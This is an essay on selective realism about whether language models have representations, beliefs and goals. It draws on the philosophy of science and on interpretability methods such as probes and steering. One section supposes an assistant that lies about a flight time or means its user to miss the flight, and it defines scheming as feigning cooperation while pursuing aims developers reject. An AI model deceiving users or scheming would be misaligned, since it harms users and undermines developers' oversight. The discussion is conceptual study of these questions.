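# Selective realism about goals, beliefs and representations in AI models

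## What it means to be a realist about a model's goals and beliefs

Selective realism is the view that some of the things a successful theory talks about exist as the theory describes them, while others are only convenient ways of speaking. Philosophers of science developed the view for posits, the things a theory says exist in order to explain observations, such as electrons or the ether that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Engineers and users now explain the behaviour of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by talking about what the models represent, believe and want. A selective realist might take talk of representations literally but treat talk of wants as only a convenient way of speaking.

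Suppose a user asks an assistant model with access to a booking service to get her to the airport tomorrow. The model finds the ticket in her email, tells her the flight leaves at nine, and books a taxi for seven. Most people would say that the model believes the flight leaves at nine and wants the user to catch it. What would make each of those statements true?

The claim that the model believes the flight leaves at nine might be true because something inside the model represents a nine o'clock departure and the booking depends on it, so that if the ticket had said eleven, the model would have booked the taxi for nine instead of seven. Or perhaps it is enough that the model's replies and bookings fit together as a believer's would, whatever happens inside it. The claim that the model wants the user to catch her flight can be read in the same two ways, but the booking is also consistent with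 other explanations. The model may aim to finish the task she set, or to produce a reply that users rate highly. It may also have no aim, and have simply learned that bookings two hours ahead tend to follow requests like hers.

### The three claims within realism

Realism about a belief or a goal combines three claims, and a person can drop one and keep the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* makes this division for scientific theories in general. The metaphysical claim is that the thing exists independently of minds. Since a belief is ordinarily part of a mind, for beliefs this means that the model has the belief whether or not anybody describes it that way. The semantic claim is that statements about the thing are literal, so "the model believes the flight leaves at nine" is true or false in the same way as "the taxi is yellow". The epistemological claim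 is that people can know whether such statements are true, even though nobody can see a belief. Antirealism is any position that drops at least one of the three.

An eliminativist reads the sentence about the model's belief literally and holds that it is false, because nothing in the world corresponds to the word "believes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* illustrates how strong this claim is by contrasting demons with light. Medicine abandoned demons altogether because nothing in modern accounts of mental disorder resembles them. When the theory of light changed enormously, physicists still held that light existed and concluded that it was a form of electromagnetic radiation. So a discovery that models' beliefs are very unlike human ones would not by itself show that models have none. A milder view is also called eliminativism. Someone could grant that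 the model has a belief about the flight and still want the word kept out of the science of AI, just as botany has no use for the category of weeds even though weeds exist.

Fictionalists usually also deny that a model's goals and beliefs exist, but they go on talking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007) separates an ontological thesis, that the things in question do not exist, from a linguistic one, that people who talk about them are not trying to say what is literally true. (Some fictionalists hold only that people ought not to try, and some are agnostic about whether the things exist.) A fictionalist would still say that the model wants the user to catch her flight, because this is a quick way to work out what it will do if the airline changes the time. In the most common version, the sentence keeps its ordinary meaning, but the speaker is not asserting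 it.

Traditional instrumentalism denies that sentences about unobservable things can be true or false, and treats them as devices for predicting what people can observe. On this view, "The model believes the flight leaves at nine" is a rule for expecting certain replies and bookings. Many philosophers use the term more loosely, calling someone an instrumentalist who simply denies that a thing exists but recommends talking about it anyway. That position is hard to distinguish from fictionalism.

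The neutral position gives up only the claim to knowledge. Its best-known form is constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1980. He takes sentences about electrons literally and grants that they are true or false, but thinks that accepting a theory requires believing only what it says about observable things. In the taxi example, a constructive empiricist would accept that the reply and the booking happened and have no opinion about whether a belief lay behind them. A person might also be neutral just because nobody has yet run the right experiment. The word "unobservable" does not fit the inside of a language model well, since researchers with access can record every number in it, although they cannot simply look up whether those numbers amount to a belief.

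A selective realist chooses among these attitudes separately for each posit, and must give a rule for choosing. Philosophers of science disagree about what that rule should be.

### Propositional attitudes

Beliefs and desires are what philosophers call propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives their standard form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude, and P is a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. In "the model believes that the flight leaves at nine", the subject is the model, the attitude is believing, and the proposition is that the flight leaves at nine.

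Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. A belief is supposed to match the world, so if a flight leaves at ten, a belief that it leaves at another time is mistaken. With a desire, the world is supposed to come to match the attitude. If the user misses her plane, the desire for her to catch it is unsatisfied, but it was not a mistake. The same proposition can be believed or desired, and confusing the two can be serious. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

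Beliefs and desires explain action together. Philosophers who treat everyday psychology as a theory often cite a law of roughly this form: if someone wants P, believes that P will not happen unless Q does, and believes she can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, she tries to bring about Q. The model wants the user to catch the flight, believes she will not unless a taxi comes by seven, and can order one, so it does. The dominant view among philosophers of mind is now that such explanations are causal, which means that the belief and the desire produced the booking. But because the two work as a pair, a different belief combined with a different desire can predict the same behaviour. A model that believed the flight left at six and wanted the user to miss it might also say "nine" and book the taxi for seven.

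### What is inside a language model

Behaviour leaves that sort of question open, so much depends on what researchers can find inside the model. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and transforms these lists layer by layer, until the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training.

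Chalmers connects this to an old distinction between attitudes that are active at a given moment and attitudes that a person has even when asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, activations would encode the active attitudes and weights the standing ones. For example, the model's activations would encode the nine o'clock departure it has just read off a ticket, and its weights would encode that passengers should reach an airport well before departure.

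*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how training sets a model's weights in two stages. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across trillions of words of text and code. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then posttrain the model on example conversations and human rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner argue that the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained this way only predicts tokens and so cannot believe anything, which they say also leaves out posttraining.

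Most research on the insides of networks relies on the working assumption that activations contain features, patterns that each stand for one concept. A feature is often a direction, a particular combination of values across many units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use the word "feature" both for the pattern in the network and for the thing in the world it stands for. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. In the report's taxi example, the vehicle is a pattern of numbers and the content is a departure at nine.

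The most famous example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers trained a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activations using 34 million units, of which only about a hundred were active at any time. One unit responded to both text about the bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the matching direction in the model, its responses kept returning to the bridge. Chalmers adds that other bridges could also activate the feature, so its content may not match its label exactly.

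That experiment used steering, which means changing activations along a chosen direction to see how the output changes. The other basic tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, so researchers combine probes with interventions like steering.

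A persona is the character a model speaks as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it by the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A network that learns to predict text by many speakers can play many characters, and posttraining makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) summarises the "persona selection" account, on which posttraining selects this character from the wider set and refines it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found some trace of this process in activations. It compared activations for the default assistant with those for a range of other characters, and found that the difference lined up with the main direction along which the characters varied.

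Personas complicate the question of who wants the user to catch her flight. The assistant character may want this, much as Hamlet wants revenge, but that would not settle whether the network playing the character wants anything.

### Representation, belief and goal

Of the three posits, representation is the least demanding. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses as information about that thing, and that can be wrong. Millière and Buckner show how to test for one using grammatical number, and the same method applies to the taxi example. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on thousands of travel conversations until it reliably reads the departure time from the model's activations. She then changes only the activation pattern for the departure time, from nine to eleven, and the model books the taxi for nine instead of seven. So the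 activations carry the information and the model uses it. Next she finds a conversation in which the ticket said nine in the evening but the model booked a morning taxi. The probe reads nine in the morning, and correcting the pattern corrects the booking. This would be decent evidence that the model had misrepresented the time rather than, say, made a subtraction error. It still depends on some theory of what the pattern is for, because without one there is no standard for calling the pattern wrong. Philosophers usually look to the system's training history to determine what the pattern is for.

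A belief requires more than a representation, though theories differ about how much more. Roughly, the state should serve as the model's general view of the matter. It should affect the model's answers when the user asks what time to set her alarm or whether she can take a call at half past eight, and it should persist when the wording changes. Millière and Buckner describe the position of the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who think the evidence for representations in language models is strong but are more doubtful about beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change from one prompt to another.

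For a model to have a goal, an outcome must guide what it does, so that if the taxi cancels, the model looks for another. A state that only tracks how things are isn't enough. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, the system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most AI agents don't meet this standard for desire because they get their goals from their designers.

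Goals are also harder to look for. To train a probe, a researcher needs examples labeled with the right answers. The researcher can get the departure time from the ticket but has no comparable source for what the model wanted. Chalmers argues more generally that probing suits belief-like states and does not obviously extend to goals without independent information about them. His broadest notion of a goal covers even a thermostat, which represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. Attributing a goal in that sense assumes little more than attributing a representation. The ranking of the three posits holds for goals in the fuller sense, as the contents of desires.

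Someone could therefore accept the departure-time experiment and still doubt that the model has a goal. She would agree that a state in the network represents nine o'clock, that the booking depends on this state, and that the state can be wrong. But she might say that the model goes from a nine o'clock departure to a taxi at seven out of a habit left over from posttraining, and that "it wants the user to catch her flight" is a convenient description of this habit. It is less clear whether she can accept the belief without the goal, since the everyday explanation of the booking needed both the belief and the desire.

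### Lying, deception and scheming

Whether models really have goals and beliefs matters in practice to safety researchers, because they hope to catch dishonest models by examining their internal states. Williams and colleagues give the usual definitions, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to form a false belief, and lying means asserting something false that one does not believe. Scheming, in which a model feigns cooperation while working towards aims its developers would reject, also presupposes goals.

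In the earlier example, the flight really leaves at six. If the model misread the ticket and said "nine", it made an error. If it believed "six" and said "nine", it lied. If it also meant the user to miss her plane, it was trying to deceive her. The reply and the taxi are the same in all three cases. Someone who is a realist about the model's beliefs but not its goals can accuse it of lying, but not of trying to deceive her.

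One can define deception without referring to inner states. A model would then count as deceptive if it persistently gave misleading answers where users predictably misunderstood them, whatever its "motivations". Williams and colleagues reply that people who plan to detect deception from a model's internals already assume a richer definition, on which whether the model deceived anyone depends partly on those internals.

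## Which parts of a successful theory to believe

A selective realist needs a rule for which of a theory's posits to accept. The main rules came from a dispute about physics and chemistry. Realists argued that successful theories must be roughly true, and their critics responded by listing successful theories that turned out to be false.

### The no-miracles argument

Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that every philosophy of science except realism turns scientific success into a miracle. In steps, the argument is:

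1. The best scientific theories are extremely successful. They predict events accurately and let people control them in detail.
2. If these theories were far from the truth, their success would be a miracle.
3. An explanation without a miracle is better than one with a miracle, and people should believe the best explanation.
4. So the best theories are probably true, or approximately true.

Bas van Fraassen, the constructive empiricist, replied that scientists throw away theories that fail, so the ones still in use are bound to be successful. That may explain why scientists have successful theories in general, but it doesn't explain why a particular theory works.

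Other critics see a statistical mistake in the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also comes out positive for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, testing a thousand people would produce about 101 positive results, only one of them from a sick person. Someone who tests positive would therefore have about a 1% chance of being ill, not the 90% that the test's error rate might suggest. In the same way, even if false theories rarely succeed, success is weak evidence of truth when nearly all the candidate theories are false, and nobody knows what share of them are. John Worrall thinks this objection misreads the argument by recasting it in terms of probabilities. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender accept the objection and conclude that philosophers should stop defending or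 attacking science as a whole and argue about one theory at a time.

### The pessimistic induction

The historical case against realism comes from Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. Philosophers call it the pessimistic induction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) lays it out roughly like this:

1. Many past theories were successful, although according to current science their central terms refer to nothing.
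2. Current theories are not different in kind from those theories.
3. So the central terms of current theories will probably turn out to refer to nothing too, and people should not believe that the theories are even approximately true.

Laudan lists twelve such theories, including those about the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston that chemists thought burning things gave off, and the vital forces of early physiology. His best case is the ether. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in this medium. Siméon Poisson showed that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which seemed absurd, but experimenters found the spot. James Clerk Maxwell later remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Atomic theory did badly over the same period, although atoms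 exist, so a theory can also fail even when it is about real things.

Boaz Miller's *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* separates this induction from a simpler argument that uses the same history. If success were a reliable sign of truth, nearly all successful theories would be true. Laudan's list shows that they are not, so success is not a reliable sign. This argument predicts nothing about current theories. It is also harder to answer with the point about base rates, because it requires only enough counterexamples to show that success does not reliably indicate truth.

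Realists can shorten the list by counting only mature theories that made novel predictions, meaning predictions of facts the theories were not built to fit. Phlogiston and the crystalline spheres might then drop out, but the ether stays, and so does caloric, the fluid that many chemists and physicists once identified with heat. The remaining option is to say that these theories were partly true and that the true parts produced their success. Laudan anticipated this reply. He objected that realists had always treated a successful test as evidence for the whole theory, including its deepest assumptions, and that they would have to give this up if a test supported only some parts, which selective realists are willing to do.

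Selective realists have to say which parts of a theory to believe. Anjan Chakravartty (2017), in *Reflections on new thinking about scientific realism*, notes that philosophers usually require a selection rule to work in advance, by identifying the parts of a current theory that are likely to survive. Looking back at Fresnel's theory and approving whatever physicists still believe doesn't meet this requirement, because the same method can't be used on a theory that nobody has replaced yet.

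### Believing what the prediction needed

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos tell realists to believe the parts of a theory that scientists needed to derive its successful predictions. Kitcher calls these working posits and contrasts them with idle ones, which don't contribute to the theory's success.

Psillos's main example is caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be. Newton's figure for the speed of sound in air was roughly 15% too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed in caloric, corrected it by supposing that a sound wave compresses the air too quickly for the heat to escape. The trapped heat raises the pressure, which makes the wave travel faster. Psillos argues in *Scientific Realism: How Science Tracks Truth* (1999) that Laplace's calculation needs the claim about trapped heat but works equally well whether heat is a fluid or the motion of molecules. Physicists still accept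 the claim about rapid compression, though they have abandoned caloric.

Psillos treats the ether differently, because he grants that Fresnel and his successors needed something to carry light waves. He thinks "ether" always referred to the electromagnetic field, since the field does the job they introduced the ether to do. Laudan had already objected that an earlier version of this idea makes reference too easy. If a word refers to whatever causes the relevant observations, then Aristotle was talking about curved spacetime when he discussed why stones fall. Psillos therefore adds that a term refers to something only if that thing fits a core description, which consists of whatever must be true of the thing for it to play its causal role.

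Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, argues that scientists have been bad at telling which parts of their own theories belong in that core. Maxwell concluded that energy could not cross space without a material medium. Antoine Lavoisier wrote that it was hard to conceive of the phenomena of heat without a real, material fluid. The biologist August Weismann insisted that cells could not differ from one another if each carried the same hereditary material, although for the most part they do. Each was a leading expert, and later scientists dropped the assumption he thought necessary. Stanford therefore sees little reason to trust today's experts when they say that a posit is indispensable. A philosopher who sorts the working posits from the idle ones two centuries later has the benefit of hindsight.

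Historians have also found predictions where it is hard to tell which parts of the theory were responsible for the success. Chakravartty reports that Gauvain Leconte re-examined the bright spot and found that Poisson and Fresnel derived it in different ways, from incompatible assumptions about light. The assumptions they shared are too weak to yield the prediction. Timothy Lyons (2016), in *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism*, points to the discovery of Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated the position of an unseen planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and astronomers found one there. But Le Verrier put its mass at about twice the actual value and Adams at nearly three times, and both overestimated its orbital period by more than 50 years.

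Peter Vickers has a reply that fits cases like Neptune, which is that a false assumption often entails a weaker claim that would have given the same prediction. When Niels Bohr predicted the colours of light that ionised helium gives off, he assumed that the electron circles the nucleus in fixed orbits. It doesn't, but his assumption entails that the electron can have only certain energies, and those energies are enough to predict the colours. Similarly, Le Verrier and Adams needed a heavy body in roughly the right direction at the time, and their mistaken orbits happened to put one there. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers 2013) considers a recipe for separating, in advance, at least some of the posits that a prediction needs from idle ones.

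Chakravartty thinks a realist gains little by learning only which claims a success does not support, and he is right that she must also endorse the weaker claims. She can sometimes do that without hindsight. For example, someone in Laplace's day could have checked whether the calculation still worked without the fluid. When no one can run such a check, the rule depends on an expert's judgment of what is indispensable, and Stanford's examples are good evidence against relying on that judgment.

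### Believing in what scientists can use

Ian Hacking's rule came from a conversation with a friend who was looking for a loose quark, a particle whose charge is a fraction of an electron's. The experimenters cooled a small ball of niobium until it became superconducting, held it up with a magnetic field and gradually changed its electric charge. There was a quark on the ball if the charge passed from negative to positive at one third of an electron's charge instead of at zero. Hacking asked how they changed the charge, and his friend said that they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise the charge and with electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

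The experiment tested for quarks, and the electrons were part of the equipment. Hacking's view, called entity realism, is that people should believe in an unobservable thing once scientists can reliably use it to investigate something else. He did not extend this to theories of the electron. As Miller explains, Hacking thought that experimenters need only a few "home truths" about electrons, such as their mass, charge and spin, and that physicists could keep these while their deeper theories changed. Nancy Cartwright reached a similar position in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). She argued that the fundamental laws of physics are not literally true of real objects, but that anyone who accepts a causal explanation has to accept that the cause exists.

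Hacking said that he was not inferring that electrons exist from the success of the experiments, but Reiner and Pierson (1995) think his argument depends on inference to the best explanation as much as other realist arguments do. Miller also finds that it can be read as a restricted no-miracles argument. It appeals to the detailed control that modern experimenters have, which is a much more impressive success than those on Laudan's list. Read this way, Hacking's argument survives the pessimistic induction better than Putnam's does, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects inference to the best explanation altogether.

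A more common complaint is that manipulation needs theory. Nobody can see an electron leave the gun, so the experimenters must rely on some account of electrons to say that they sprayed electrons. Someone who rejects every such account seems able to believe only that something lowers the charge on the ball. Hacking can answer that the home truths are enough to identify the particle. This seems right, but it means that an entity realist believes some descriptions as well as some entities, and needs to say which descriptions.

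In a semiconductor, a hole is a place where an electron is missing. Engineers treat holes as positively charged particles, move them around and build transistors with them. Axel Gelfert argued in 2003 that holes therefore pass Hacking's test, even though they are really the collective behavior of many electrons. Successful manipulation is strong evidence that the experimenter is acting on some real cause, but weaker evidence that the cause is the kind of thing she thinks it is.

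The rule also excludes a great deal, including black holes, as Miller notes. Hacking himself defended a modest antirealism about astronomy, where nobody can manipulate the objects. Shapere (1993) replied in *Astronomy and Antirealism* that neither Hacking's scientific arguments nor his philosophy supported that conclusion. An entity realist could avoid the problem by treating manipulation as one good reason for belief among others. Hacking described another such reason, using the example of dense bodies in blood platelets. These bodies show up under both light and electron microscopes, which work by very different physical processes, and it would be an odd coincidence if both produced the same illusion. This reasoning depends on the instruments being independent. If technicians adjust a new microscope until it agrees with the old one, the agreement is little evidence that what they show is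 real.

### Believing the equations

In 1989 John Worrall proposed that realists believe what a theory says about the structure of the world and suspend judgement about the nature of the things in it. This is structural realism, and the standard case is the move from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's. Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light vibrating in the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays, the height of the reflected wave divided by the height of the incoming wave is

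tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. Fresnel thought these were waves in an elastic solid. In Maxwell's theory, as physicists now understand it, they are waves in an electromagnetic field and no solid exists, but the same formula follows. Worrall concludes that Fresnel was wrong about what light is and right about its structure. The success of his theory is then no miracle, and its later rejection is no reason to doubt the structure of current theories.

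Structure can survive when one theory replaces another, even if it isn't expressed as an equation. Chemists who believed in phlogiston grouped burning, breathing and the rusting of metals as one kind of process, and saw the smelting of ore as the reverse. Lavoisier kept this grouping when he replaced phlogiston with oxygen.

Structural realism has two versions. In Worrall's version, objects have natures that people may never know. James Ladyman argued in 1998 that structural realists should treat structure, rather than objects, as basic to the world itself. His idea of structure includes what would happen under other conditions. Physicists have replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but they still accept his explanation of why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth, along with the predictions that go with it.

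The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised the main difficulty in 1928, against an earlier structuralism of Bertrand Russell's. To see it, one first needs a precise way to state a theory's structure. The usual device is a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Take the miniature theory "electrons leave the gun, and electrons make the screen glow". Now replace the word for the unobservable thing with a variable: "there is some property such that things with that property leave the gun and make the screen glow". In general, a theory Π with observational terms O and theoretical terms T,

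Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ)

becomes

∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ)

where ∃t means "there is some t". The result no longer names electrons but keeps every observable consequence of the original.

Newman pointed out that such a claim is very easy to satisfy. Suppose someone announces that three objects a, b and c stand in a relation that holds from a to b and from b to c, and between no others. In standard logic a relation is just a set of pairs, and the set containing (a, b) and (b, c) exists whatever the objects are. So the announcement is true of any three chairs, and a listener learns only that there are at least three objects. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied this to whole theories. If a theory is consistent and its observable consequences are all true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided the world contains the right number of things. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy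 and Ramsification*, argues in detail for a similar result. A structural realist who believes only the Ramsey sentence therefore believes hardly anything that an antirealist denies.

Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that the Ramsey sentence expresses only the theory's empirical content, but they understand empirical content in a way they think is enough for realism. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi instead restrict which relations count. If the variable ranges only over natural or causally significant properties, an arbitrary set of pairs cannot make the sentence true, so the sentence is a substantial claim again. Ladyman also refuses to treat relations as mere sets. Restricting the relations seems the better answer, although Demopoulos objects that a theory's claims about relations that are not natural can also be significant. But the restriction changes structural realism, because a structural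 realist who adopts it believes in particular causal relations, which cannot be identified from the equations alone.

Stanford adds that later theories dropped some successful mathematics. Under Francis Galton's law of heredity, each parent contributes a quarter of a person's inherited material, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on. The law still predicts population averages fairly well, but modern genetics does not treat those fractions as an important part of how inheritance works. In Galton's day, nothing about his equation showed that it was less secure than Fresnel's.

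### Believing in the properties that instruments detect

Entity realists need to believe in some properties of the things scientists manipulate, and structural realists need to believe in some causal relations. Chakravartty's semirealism combines these commitments. In *A Metaphysics for Scientific Realism* (2007), he divides the properties in a theory into detection properties and auxiliary properties. Detection properties are the causal properties that instruments respond to, so scientists cannot describe how an instrument works without them. Auxiliary properties are all the others. He recommends believing in detection properties and suspending judgement about auxiliary ones, some of which may become detection properties as instruments improve.

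Fresnel's theory gave light an intensity and a direction. These are detection properties, because a detector in the path of the reflected beam responds to them. The detector doesn't respond to whether the beam is a vibration in an elastic solid, so the solid was an auxiliary part of the theory. To find the detection properties in a new case, Chakravartty looks for the least one must assume to make sense of the equations describing the detection.

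Stanford's examples are also a problem for Chakravartty's test, since Maxwell would have said that the least one must assume includes a medium. Chakravartty can reply that Maxwell assumed more than detection required. The test concerns a specific causal chain, from the beam to the instrument reading, and a physicist can examine that chain without waiting for the next theory. Hindsight is therefore less important, but it still matters because people decide what they must assume by trying to imagine alternatives, and Stanford has argued in later work that scientists regularly fail to imagine the theory that will replace their own.

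### Believing in causal patterns

All these rules are meant to pick out the true parts of a theory, but scientists also rely on assumptions they know to be false. Lyons gives an example from general relativity. The best-known early tests of Einstein's theory, such as the bending of starlight near the Sun, used a solution that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916. It describes a universe that contains only one perfectly round, unrotating mass. The Sun rotates, bulges and has planets. A realist who believes everything the derivation used would have to believe that the universe contains only one such mass.

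In *Truth and Reality*, Angela Potochnik responds that scientific knowledge is about causal patterns, which are regular ways in which changing one thing changes another. For example, the ideal gas law states that pressure times volume is proportional to temperature for a fixed amount of gas. Its standard explanation treats molecules as points that never interact, which is not true of any real gas. The law still shows how a real gas's pressure depends on its temperature and volume, to a good approximation and over a limited range. Potochnik thinks it can be a better explanation than the more accurate van der Waals equation, because it isolates the pattern. She compares her view to structural realism, since both concern relations.

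Alberto Cordero's *Models and representation in functional realism* defends the related view that realists should identify things by what they do and leave open what they ultimately are. He would keep Fresnel's claim that light consists of tiny transverse waves (vibrations at right angles to the direction of travel) that obey Fresnel's laws. Even this may go too far, because Richard Feynman and John Wheeler produced a theory in which there is no undulating field between charged particles, and Maxwell's equations only describe how the particles' movements are related.

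A view this cautious might not count as realism. Chakravartty warns that realists may give up so much to protect their position that they have little left to defend. Potochnik answers that a causal pattern is a fact about the world, which people can get wrong, and that it goes beyond observation because it covers what would happen if someone intervened. This separates her from antirealists, but her rule requires little belief about entities, since two people could agree fully on a pattern and still disagree about what produces it.

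### Applying the rules to a model's beliefs and goals

For a language model, the theory is the everyday psychology of belief and desire, which is successful in that people can use it to predict what the model will do. The example in the table is again the assistant that read a nine o'clock departure on a ticket and booked a taxi for seven.

| Rule | What would justify accepting its belief that the flight leaves at nine | What would justify accepting its goal that the user catch the flight |
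|---|---|---|
| Working posits | Successful new predictions about the model depend on the belief, and no weaker claim (such as that it copies times from tickets) gives the same predictions. | Successful new predictions depend on the goal, and no weaker claim (such as that it habitually books taxis two hours ahead) gives the same predictions. |
| Entity realism | Researchers can change the belief inside the model and use it to produce effects elsewhere, such as a different alarm time. | Researchers can change the goal inside the model and use it to redirect the model's plans in other tasks. |
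| Structural realism | Internal states stand in the causal relations that a belief has to evidence, to desires and to actions, whatever the states are made of. | Internal states stand in the causal relations that a desire has to beliefs and actions, so that news of a road closure leads to a new route to the same outcome. |
| Semirealism | A method of detection responds to the properties that make a state a belief, and not just to something that accompanies them. | A method of detection responds to the properties that make a state a goal, and not just to the task the user set. |
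| Causal patterns | Changing the departure time the model has accepted changes its answers and bookings in a regular way, over a stated range of conversations. | Changing the outcome the model aims at changes its actions in a regular way, over a stated range of obstacles. |

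## When accepting some posits and rejecting others is coherent

Any of these rules could lead someone to accept the model's belief about the flight and reject its goal, because there might be evidence for the belief but not for the goal. But some selections are incoherent whatever the evidence, such as accepting molecules and rejecting atoms, since a molecule is a group of atoms. Beliefs and goals might be connected just as closely, since the everyday explanation of the booking needed both.

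There is no standard list of conditions for a coherent selection. Some requirements are already in the literature, and others are a synthesis of points that philosophers have made separately:

1. The selector states her rule before she gives her verdicts. Writers on selective realism already ask for this when they require a rule to work in advance.
2. She applies the rule evenly to the posits she accepts and the posits she rejects. Critics of constructive empiricism rely on this requirement.
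3. She can identify the accepted posit without relying on the rejected one. This generalises an objection that Alan Musgrave made to constructive empiricism.
4. She accounts for the work that the rejected posit did. This is a synthesis of Kitcher's point about idle posits with a more recent argument about scientific method.
5. She says what talk about the rejected posit still means. This is also a synthesis, and it draws on van Fraassen's account of how people can use a theory they do not believe.

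A selection that meets all five may still be mistaken, since the conditions concern only whether the verdicts fit together.

### Using one standard for both posits

A change of standard can produce a selective verdict all by itself, and statistics has an exact example. Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, contrasts two formulas for choosing among statistical models, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). AIC suits someone who wants to know which model predicts best, and BIC suits someone who wants to know which model is true. Both reward fit and penalise complexity. If a model has k adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the highest probability the model can give to the data, then

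AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

and the lower score wins. With 100 observations, each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC score and about 4.6 to the BIC score.

Suppose a researcher has a record of 100 bookings. Adding a parameter for what the assistant believes lowers −2 ln L by 3, and adding one for what it wants lowers it by another 3. Under AIC she should keep both parameters, and under BIC she should drop both. If she used AIC for the belief and BIC for the goal, she would count as a selective realist even though her evidence for the two was identical.

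Uneven treatment of posits is usually hard to spot. Van Fraassen counts the moons of Jupiter as observable, because a person who went there would see them, but viruses as unobservable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* reports Paul Churchland's objection that humans only happen to be able to change their location and not their size. Van Fraassen replied that he does not intend the distinction to mark any deep difference between moons and viruses. He thinks the limits of human experience matter to what people should believe because experience is their only legitimate source of information about the world.

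Gideon Rosen found a more serious problem of the same kind for constructive empiricists, who believe that an accepted theory is right about everything observable, including things nobody will ever observe. The evidence so far supports this no better than it supports the weaker claim that the theory is right about everything observed up to now. If caution is the reason to withhold belief about electrons, it seems to be a reason to withhold belief about unobserved moons as well. Bradley Monton and van Fraassen answer that a scientist who wanted the truth only about past observations would have no scientific reason to run a new kind of experiment. Constructive empiricists need this second reason, because caution alone would limit belief to what has already been observed. Similarly, someone who accepts a model's beliefs but rejects its goals because people can only infer them from behaviour should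 check whether she inferred the beliefs the same way.

A vague rule can still be applied consistently. "Observable" is vague, and so is "believes". Muller (2004), in *Can a Constructive Empiricist Adopt the Concept of Observability?*, suggests that constructive empiricists withhold belief in borderline cases, much as a court acquits when it is in doubt. They will sometimes stay neutral about something they could have believed, but they will never believe something the rule excludes.

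### Musgrave's objection

Van Fraassen presents constructive empiricism as a doctrine about the aim of science, and he allows individuals to believe more than that aim requires. Musgrave's objection of 1985 is aimed at people who also adopt it as a policy for their own beliefs. They believe what an accepted theory implies about real, observable things and stay neutral about the rest. The objection runs as follows:

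1. According to the accepted theory of light, electrons are far too small for anyone to see, so they are unobservable.
2. "Electrons are unobservable" is a claim about electrons.
3. The policy forbids belief in claims about unobservable things.
4. So a constructive empiricist may not believe that electrons are unobservable.

She then seems unable to say which side of her own line electrons are on, because drawing the line would require her to believe the kind of claim that her position forbids her to believe.

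Van Fraassen's reply was so short that Musgrave later admitted he did not understand it. Van Fraassen argued that if electrons were real and observable, the theory of light would be wrong about something observable, because it implies that nobody can observe them. But the constructive empiricist believes that the theory is right about everything observable. She can therefore believe that if electrons are real, they are unobservable, and van Fraassen thought this was enough.

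Muller thinks this reply isn't enough, because it gives the constructive empiricist only the conditional belief that electrons are unobservable if they exist. To hold the plain belief that electrons are unobservable, she would first have to believe that they are real. Experiments can't remove this problem. If people look for something under many conditions and never see it, either it is unobservable or it does not exist, and she would have to settle one of these questions before she could answer the other. Muller wants her to have the plain belief because the difference between what she believes and what she merely uses is supposed to be objective.

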